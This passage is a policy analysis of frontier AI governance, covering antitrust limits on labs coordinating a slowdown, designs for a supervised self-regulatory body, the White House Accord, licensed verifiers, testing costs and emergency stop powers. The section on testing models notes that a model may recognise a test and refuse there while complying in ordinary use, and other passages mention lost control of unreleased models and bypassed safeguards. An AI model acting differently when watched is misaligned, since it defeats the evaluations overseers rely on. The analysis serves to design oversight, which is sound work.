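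### Why rivals cannot freely agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. A company that loses a private suit must pay three times the damage it caused, which gives companies' lawyers good reason to be cautious even when they think they would probably win.

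The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Warning each other about a security flaw or developing a common method for testing models is usually safe. An agreement not to release new models for 90 days is much riskier, because customers would get products later and a court could treat the delay as a limit on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

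A safety motive does not remove the antitrust risk. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers who argue that racing each other makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that a delay was needed to complete a particular test, but a general agreement to slow down would be hard to defend.

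Writing standards carries less antitrust risk. A 2004 federal law requires courts to judge standards bodies under the rule of reason and can limit the damages they owe. To qualify, a body must use open procedures, balance different interests and offer an appeals process. A SAFA in which three companies wrote the rules would struggle to meet those conditions. The law also doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards body.

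Encouragement from the White House would not protect the companies either. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. The officials who told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards therefore could not rule out a lawsuit by a later administration or a competitor.

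### How supervision protects an SRO

Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975) shows how a supervisor can protect a self-regulatory organization from antitrust liability. The exchange's members charged fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing. A small investor sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates and the SEC had actively used it. The SEC had abolished fixed commissions weeks before the ruling.

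The Court extended this protection in Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007). Investors accused ten investment banks of colluding to make buyers of newly issued shares pay inflated commissions or buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court threw out the case even though it assumed the SEC would disapprove of such conduct. It reasoned that the SEC supervised share offerings closely and that antitrust juries might punish banks for cooperation the SEC allowed. The protection can therefore cover harmful conduct as well as useful cooperation, so the quality of supervision matters a great deal.

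Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental licensing board, which sent letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court denied the board the immunity that states have from antitrust law because no state official outside the dental profession had reviewed the letters. Nominal supervision would not have been enough, because the supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and actually carry out the review.

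This standard is stricter than the one the Court applied to the telephone fund in Consumers' Research, where the agency's approval was enough, no matter how readily the agency gave it. The dental case concerned state boards, so it would not directly govern a federal AI regulator. But it suggests that an SRO whose supervisor approves everything it sends could be constitutional, while its members could still face antitrust suits unless Congress explicitly exempted them. SAFA has no supervisor, so it gets no protection under any of these cases.

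### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it.

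Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Lehane is probably right about companies talking to each other, since the antitrust authorities have already said that they may share information about cybersecurity. But Amodei also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace, which goes well beyond talking. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. If the request was as broad as reported, Amodei's description of a narrow waiver no longer fit it.

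Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but FINRA has the same combination, and the usual defense is that the SEC can block a rule that suppresses competition. SAFA would have no such check, so exempting SAFA alone would be harder to justify than exempting a supervised body. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

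Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the AI companies that working with competitors will attract antitrust scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance on what is allowed. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC state in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This seems a better first step than a waiver because it would reassure companies about joint research without approving a slowdown. It would not, however, stop private plaintiffs from suing.

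By November 30, Amodei was asking for legislation instead. His second essay proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. If Congress imposed the wait, companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with their rivals, which would largely remove the antitrust problem. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days. Anthropic may want to start small, but a shorter wait is also what one would expect if a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

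*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits on the same day. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, because large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that would overwhelm companies making small custom models. A high threshold would answer much of this objection by exempting most of those companies. Amodei's argument for legislation is also a reason not to rely on SAFA. He welcomed voluntary initiatives but warned that even one company abandoning its commitments could endanger the public.

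### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 is the voluntary initiative that has advanced furthest. Its signatories are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Elon Musk's SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Meta, which has kept out of SAFA. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, set up internal teams to monitor safety, hire external auditors and have independent committees of their boards review compliance.

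The Accord was at first vague about timing. On December 3, members of Clayton's Super Intelligence Force met the companies to discuss how to carry it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. By the same date, they are to announce how they will check that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

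These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but not how well. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the Accord sets no penalty for hiring a weak one. As SEC chairman, Clayton had legal power over the stock exchanges and still could not make them meet their audit-trail deadline. He has no comparable power over AI developers.

The FTC might be able to enforce some of the promises. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used it against companies that break public promises about privacy. A developer that falsely announced it had hired an independent safety auditor could face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the false claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. A promise to "aim" for a meeting would be hard to prove false.

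Punishment could also be slow. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook, now Meta, settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011. It agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order eight years later, in 2019. Trump can dismiss the FTC's commissioners, so enforcement of the Accord would depend heavily on whether he wanted it.

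The task force's 120 days end around February 1, 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline, so Clayton will have to make his recommendations with almost no evidence of how well the internal controls work. If SAFA launches on schedule, he may have a working organization to recommend as the basis of an SRO, which would give its three founders a head start in shaping the rules.

### Licensed private verifiers

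Another design keeps testing private but has the government decide who may do it. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary. Under the original bill, a certified developer would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that its model caused. The bill did not become law that year.

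Unlike an SRO, such a verifier need not have developers as members or on its board, and several verifiers can compete. It differs from an auditor accredited by SAFA because a public official, not the industry, can withdraw its license. The federal FRONTIER Act also relies on independent checks but would make them compulsory. Amodei's November plan would let either government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests. Unlike the original California bill, the plan would leave developers liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

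The legal defense in the California bill was meant to attract developers to a voluntary system, but if a verifier certified a developer after missing a danger, a victim could have lost much of his chance of compensation. Developers would also have had a reason to choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could likewise choose which credit rating agency to pay, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Government recognition of the agencies did not prevent this.

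A licensing authority could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to developers and setting the verifiers' fees. It could also retest some models itself and withdraw the license of any verifier that repeatedly missed serious dangers. To do that, it would need its own technical staff, so the government would still have to hire people who understand frontier models even if it licensed private verifiers.

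## How a supervised frontier AI body would have to be built

In July 2026 Thomas published a design for a supervised AI regulator that is more detailed than Google's or Hassabis's. He calls it a starting point, and some parts are stronger than others. Proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and the advocacy group ARI offer alternatives to most parts of his design.

### Who has to join

Any company that maintains a model above Thomas's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervisor, not the SRO, would update this number and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. The threshold determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so existing members should not control it. The supervisor could also require a company to join if it had arranged its business to avoid membership, for instance by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

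Anthropic (2026) combines a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, with its triggers of $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* combines 10²⁶ operations with $100 million a year in spending on training. Three imaginary companies show how much the choice matters:

| Imaginary company | Thomas | Anthropic | ARI |
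|---|---|---|---|
| A startup with a model at 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $150 million a year in training costs, $400 million in total research spending and little revenue | Member | Not covered | Covered |
| A large company whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, with $3 billion a year in AI research spending | Not a member | Covered | Not covered |
| A small firm that downloads a frontier model, adapts it for $5 million and sells access | Not a member, but bound by rules for open models | Not covered | Not covered |

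Financial triggers spare small companies the cost of compliance, but how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. ARI acknowledges that a computing threshold may eventually miss models as capable as today's best, because training methods keep improving.

A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could determine which developers must register and take a capability test. The strictness of the remaining rules would then depend on the result. Thomas would have the supervisor set the test, which seems better than leaving it to the new body, as Hassabis would.

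### Which agency should supervise it

After Trump v. Slaughter, Thomas sees no reason to prefer a nominally independent agency, so he compares the possible supervisors by expertise. The SEC knows more about SROs than any other agency, but it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A new agency would have no old habits to overcome, but Congress would find it harder to agree on one, and the agency might need years to get started. Committees of several agencies have been cumbersome in finance.

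Thomas would therefore split CAISI. Its model testing and its coordination with other agencies would become the core of a new supervisor within the Commerce Department, while its work on standards, foreign AI and international cooperation would stay with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate. Commerce's traditional role of promoting industry is a drawback, but Thomas thinks any supervisor will now follow the politics of the party in power.

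A supervisor that tests models itself also has its own evidence, whereas the CFTC relied on the same forged reports from Peregrine as the SRO it oversaw.

The obvious alternative to an SRO is a larger CAISI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI permanent, giving it access to classified computers and letting it hire under flexible rules like those of CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes chip factories. Once CAISI was ready, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release and finish by a legal deadline. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

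That deadline protects developers from an agency that never finishes its work. But a company that disliked the tests could lobby for a smaller CAISI budget, so that the agency lacked the staff to finish on time. The rule would be safer if a late evaluation led to an automatic but limited extension.

ARI would have government examiners check every covered developer from the start, perhaps under the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. This seriously challenges Thomas's case for an SRO, which depends heavily on the claim that Congress will not let an agency pay market salaries. However, neither OpenAI nor ARI shows that flexible hiring rules would allow the $1 million a year that Thomas assumes a good engineer costs.

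### A board that both sides must accept

An AI SRO would have only about a dozen members, and any one of them could cripple it by ceasing to cooperate. In April, Thomas wanted every member to have a board seat. He now wants members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, because a firm with a guaranteed seat can more easily push for rules that suit only itself. He would still give each founding developer a seat at first if politically necessary.

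Public governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so a president could not replace the whole board in one presidential term. A nominating committee with a public majority would propose new public governors. Each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting public governors, and the supervisor could veto the appointment.

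Suppose the board has five industry governors and eight public ones. A candidate backed by all eight public governors and two industry governors would still lose, with ten of the thirteen votes. Three industry governors can therefore keep out anyone they consider too strict. If they rejected every candidate until three public governors had left, the board would be split five to five.

Thomas has a reason for this rule, since governors the industry respects may find it easier to get companies to obey rules. But the rule gives the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain it. A statute could limit the damage by keeping outgoing governors in office until the board agrees on successors, or by letting the supervisor choose from the committee's list after a few months.

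The first board has to be chosen another way, because there are no governors yet to elect it. Thomas proposes that Congress either name the first public governors or set up a committee to select them, with members from industry, the supervisor and civil society, along with politicians. He wants people with political judgment and experience challenging executives, and thinks they need to understand AI but don't need to be eminent scientists.

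He would also let only the board remove its members. This would protect them from the president, but a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about HISA might conclude that a supervisor without the power to remove board members had too little control. Letting the supervisor remove a member only for misconduct, after a hearing, would be a reasonable compromise.

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a board's makeup can secure independence. They propose dividing the work among separate organizations. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. The article's examples of such institutions are RAND, a research organization with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology,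 a civil-liberties nonprofit.

This would remove the conflict of interest more thoroughly than any voting rule could. But it would need a reliable source of outside money, and each of the three organizations could blame the others for a missed danger. Britain had a similar problem when it divided responsibility for investment firms among several regulators.

### Rules with a deadline

The supervisor in Thomas's design would combine two existing powers. Like FERC, it could order the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the supervisor could issue its own rule, as the SEC can. It would have to stay within the subjects that Congress had assigned to the SRO, invite public comment, and give reasons. A court could settle disputes.

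Thomas does not say how long the deadline should be. FERC gave NERC 90 days for substation security, which might be a sensible maximum for an urgent AI rule. The threat works only if the supervisor could really write the rule itself, so the government would still have to hire some of the scarce experts the SRO was supposed to collect, though fewer than it would need without an SRO.

Since the supervisor must approve every rule before it takes effect, frequent changes to tests could overwhelm it. The supervisor could instead approve a rule that specifies which ability to measure, what counts as failure and how testers must guard against leaks. The SRO's staff could then choose the test questions and replace any that became public, but would need the supervisor's approval to change the passing standard.

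ARI wants a government regulator, rather than the industry, to draft minimum standards and update them regularly, using developers' published practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. The regulator could not reduce the public's margin of safety in any update or drop a risk that Congress had listed. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the three leading developers have each retreated from their own safety commitments or worked around them over the past two years. Senator Cantwell would likewise have NIST develop the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

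The ban on weaker standards is probably the most useful part of ARI's plan, and Congress could apply it to an SRO too. But a costly, useless test could survive under the ban because nobody can prove that dropping it is safe. Whether the industry or the government writes the first draft matters less if the supervisor has enough staff to reject a bad one.

### Testing models that never leave the company

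Thomas would have one group of staff design the tests and another examine the developers. Examiners would look at how a developer chose its training data, trained the model and monitored it after release. Models used only by the developer's own staff would also have to pass the tests. ARI and its allies made a similar demand in their September letter to the Senate, where they complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

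OpenAI's plan is weaker here. Its mandatory evaluation comes before public release, although certified outside assessors would periodically look at powerful internal models. Anthropic would have developers report publicly on their riskier internal models at least every six months. A developer could build and use several generations of a model in that time.

The start of internal use is hard to define, because engineers may try out a partly trained model every day. Examining every version would be unworkable, but a rule could require a test before a model gets access to the internet or to the systems that train its successors. ARI would also require confidential quarterly reports on how far a developer has automated its own research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that humans check. Developers would have to report a major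 change within four business days. Examiners could use these numbers to decide what to investigate, though the numbers would not prove that a model was safe.

An AI examiner has no equivalent of a bank's records to check a result against. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that benchmarks become less useful as models improve, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a model can change after it is tested.

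Rare behavior is especially hard to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, testers who run it 200 times have about an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. With millions of users, the same behavior could occur thousands of times.

Repeating a test does not help if the model recognizes it. A model might refuse a dangerous request in a test but comply with a similar one in ordinary work. Testers can disguise their questions, compare the results with records of real use and study the model's internal workings, but none of these methods is fully reliable. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would have the new body describe its early results as provisional and certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. This accurately reflects the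 limits of the science, but Arthur Andersen also passed reviews of its procedures, so examiners would still need to test the models.

A frontier AI body would also need more secrecy than a financial one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A report on how a model helps make a pathogen could be useful to a terrorist, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. Google would let the body's staff hold security clearances. The article proposes three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

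Classified evidence would also complicate hearings. A developer can't answer a charge if none of its lawyers or scientists is allowed to read the test results, so each member would need some people with security clearances before a dispute arose.

### Who may stop a model

An AI regulator sometimes has to act before anyone has suffered harm, when the evidence is weaker, because a developer could not undo an epidemic its model helped cause the way a broker can repay a cheated customer.

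Thomas expects most disputes to end with the developer fixing the problem. The SRO would impose lighter measures, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would decide on large fines and whether to suspend models already in use. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. If the SRO neglected its duty, the supervisor could punish it or act against the developer directly.

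Only public governors should hear appeals to the board. Thomas argues that members will want the rules enforced against their rivals, which is probably true, but it is also a good reason not to let members judge those rivals.

Thomas does not set out an emergency procedure, and ARI's is the best developed of the alternatives. It would let certain senior officials stop a model's development, internal use or release at once, or recall a model from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The FRONTIER Act in the House would require a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

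Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers several ways to limit such powers. One is to let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of serious danger, and not on its own opinion of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but the agency could not act on a danger that its own staff found and the evaluator missed.

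An order to stop a model is useful only if the developer can obey it. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Licensed safety officers

Thomas would have every developer appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO to sign off on required evaluations. An officer who approved a false report could lose the license, which would also bar them from the same job at another developer. The officers would also sit on a joint committee, modeled on a technical committee at NERC, that could warn the SRO's board directly about new dangers.

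A license would give an officer a reason to resist pressure from his boss and a credential he could take elsewhere. FINRA already relies heavily on penalties against individuals. But the developer would still pay the officer's salary and decide whether to promote him, and professional licenses did not stop Andersen's accountants from approving Enron's accounts. The company might also blame the officer for a decision its executives had made.

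Licensing would therefore work best alongside other protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to protect employees who report dangers, and Anthropic also wants it to require companies to name the executive responsible for their safety framework. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose building a profession of outside evaluators, with scholarships in exchange for public service and rules to keep evaluators from using the job as a route into an AI company.

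### Foreign and open-weight models

Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules to reach American customers, but Thomas would give them no vote. He compares them to foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges, which follow listing rules they did not write. He also thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help test the hacking abilities of American models.

For a foreign model whose weights are secret, the law could bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering it until the SRO had certified it. This would cover most business use, but, as Thomas admits, it would not stop a determined person from connecting to a server abroad.

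Open-weight models need a different rule because the developer may have no business in the United States and no reason to cooperate. Thomas would put the duty on American companies that offer these models to others. The supervisor would test the models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Anyone offering a registered model would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. If a model failed, whoever had submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test.

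The register would spare hundreds of small companies the cost of testing the same model. But a criminal who downloads the weights will not sign a declaration and may be able to remove the safeguards. Testers should therefore measure what an open model can do with and without its safeguards.

No licensing rule can keep open models away from criminals, so the better response may be to make attacks less damaging. Anthropic proposes investments in disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which would help no matter which model an attacker used. For the long run, Thomas favors Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. That requires governments to trust each other's tests, which the United States and China are unlikely to do soon.

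### Illustration: a failed test 20 days before launch

In this example, a developer plans to release a model in 20 days, and the SRO's examiners find that, despite its safeguards, the model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. The table follows Thomas's route of appeal, with only public governors hearing the case at the board. He sets no times, so those in the table are optimistic assumptions.

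| Day | What happens | Time to planned launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Examiners report the failure to the developer and the supervisor | 20 days |
| 1–5 | A second team repeats the test, and the developer looks for errors | 19–15 days |
| 8 | An SRO panel hears the case and upholds the finding | 12 days |
| 12 | The board's public governors reject an appeal | 8 days |
| 19 | The supervisor reviews the evidence from scratch and blocks the release | 1 day |
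| 20 | The developer asks a federal court to suspend the order | Planned launch |
| 34 | The court rules on that request | 14 days after |

If the supervisor took even two days longer, the launch date would pass without a decision. The developer might agree to wait, but if it refused, the supervisor would need to order an interim hold.

Under ARI's rule, a hold ordered on day 0 would lapse on day 3, before the second team had finished its work, unless the government went to court. A hold ordered on day 19 would cover the launch and give the government until day 22 to prepare a case using the full record. The supervisor should therefore wait until day 19 if it can do so safely. If outside partners were already using the model, the supervisor would have to cut off their access on day 0 and accept an early court case.

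The court's decision on day 34 would settle only whether the order stayed in force during the lawsuit, and the full case could take many months. The developer might do better to repair the safeguards. If it began on day 5 and took five days to repair them and five to retest, it could pass by day 15 and still launch on time. This supports Thomas's preference for fixing problems over punishing them, although the repair would help little if the developer planned to publish the weights.

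Under OpenAI's rival plan, the same developer could launch on day 20 if it published the findings and explained its response. Under Anthropic's rival draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, one failed test might not persuade a judge to block the release.

### Illustration: what the body would cost

If the SRO employed 200 specialists at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year each, their salaries would total $200 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The salaries would equal about 0.03 percent of that.

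Testing also needs computing power. If renting an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, which is an assumption, one chip running all year costs $26,280. The total then depends mainly on how many chips the testers use:

| Chips in use all year | Computing | Computing and salaries | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | $26 million | $226 million | 0.03% |
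| 10,000 | $263 million | $463 million | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | $1,314 million | $1,514 million | 0.21% |

Computing costs more than salaries above about 7,600 chips. The largest version would cost nearly as much as FINRA's projected revenue for 2026. These totals exclude offices, lawyers, support staff and secure buildings for classified work, but the industry could evidently afford even the largest.

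If a dozen developers split the cost of the $463 million version equally, each would pay about $39 million a year, and a large one could threaten to withhold its share. Thomas would instead charge companies that provide computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so users of foreign and open models on American servers would contribute too. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget.

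This is similar to charging electricity users to fund NERC, and it makes the SRO less dependent on any one developer. The largest companies would still have influence, since Google, for example, both rents out computing power and builds frontier models. A fee fixed by law would at least make it hard for Google to reduce its payment after an unwelcome test result.

### What the president could do without Congress

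Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government mobilize industry for national defense. The president would sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to form an early version of the SRO. This body would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and the law would protect its members from antitrust suits.

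That protection covers members only for actions that follow the approved agreement. Section 708 of the Act also requires a finding that there may be a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chairman, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would do. The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is suspicious of such exemptions. Shared tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would fit the law's purpose fairly well, but a general slowdown in AI development would be harder to justify.

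The agreement would also remain voluntary, so Meta could stay out and a member could leave after failing a test. Thomas notes that early participants would help set norms likely to last once Congress recognized the SRO. He means this as an incentive to join, but it could also let a few large developers shape the rules before any public governor took office. The president could reduce that risk by requiring an independent majority on the first board and public comment on the guidelines.

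Government purchasing rules would put some additional pressure on developers to comply. Thomas proposes that federal agencies buy only from companies that meet the approved standards. OpenAI proposes barring unevaluated frontier models from government devices and prohibiting agencies from buying services that rely on such models for sensitive work. A developer that sells widely to the government would have a strong reason to comply, but one that gives its model away could ignore the rules.

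The White House already has a voluntary testing arrangement. In his executive order of June 2, Trump asked developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release and to help choose the trusted partners who get early access, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026). A proto-SRO could carry out some of this testing, but the order does not require developers to take part.

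The June export controls on Anthropic were compulsory and needed no new statute. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), officials imposed them after discovering that users could bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. But export controls restrict foreigners' access, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers Americans from within the country.
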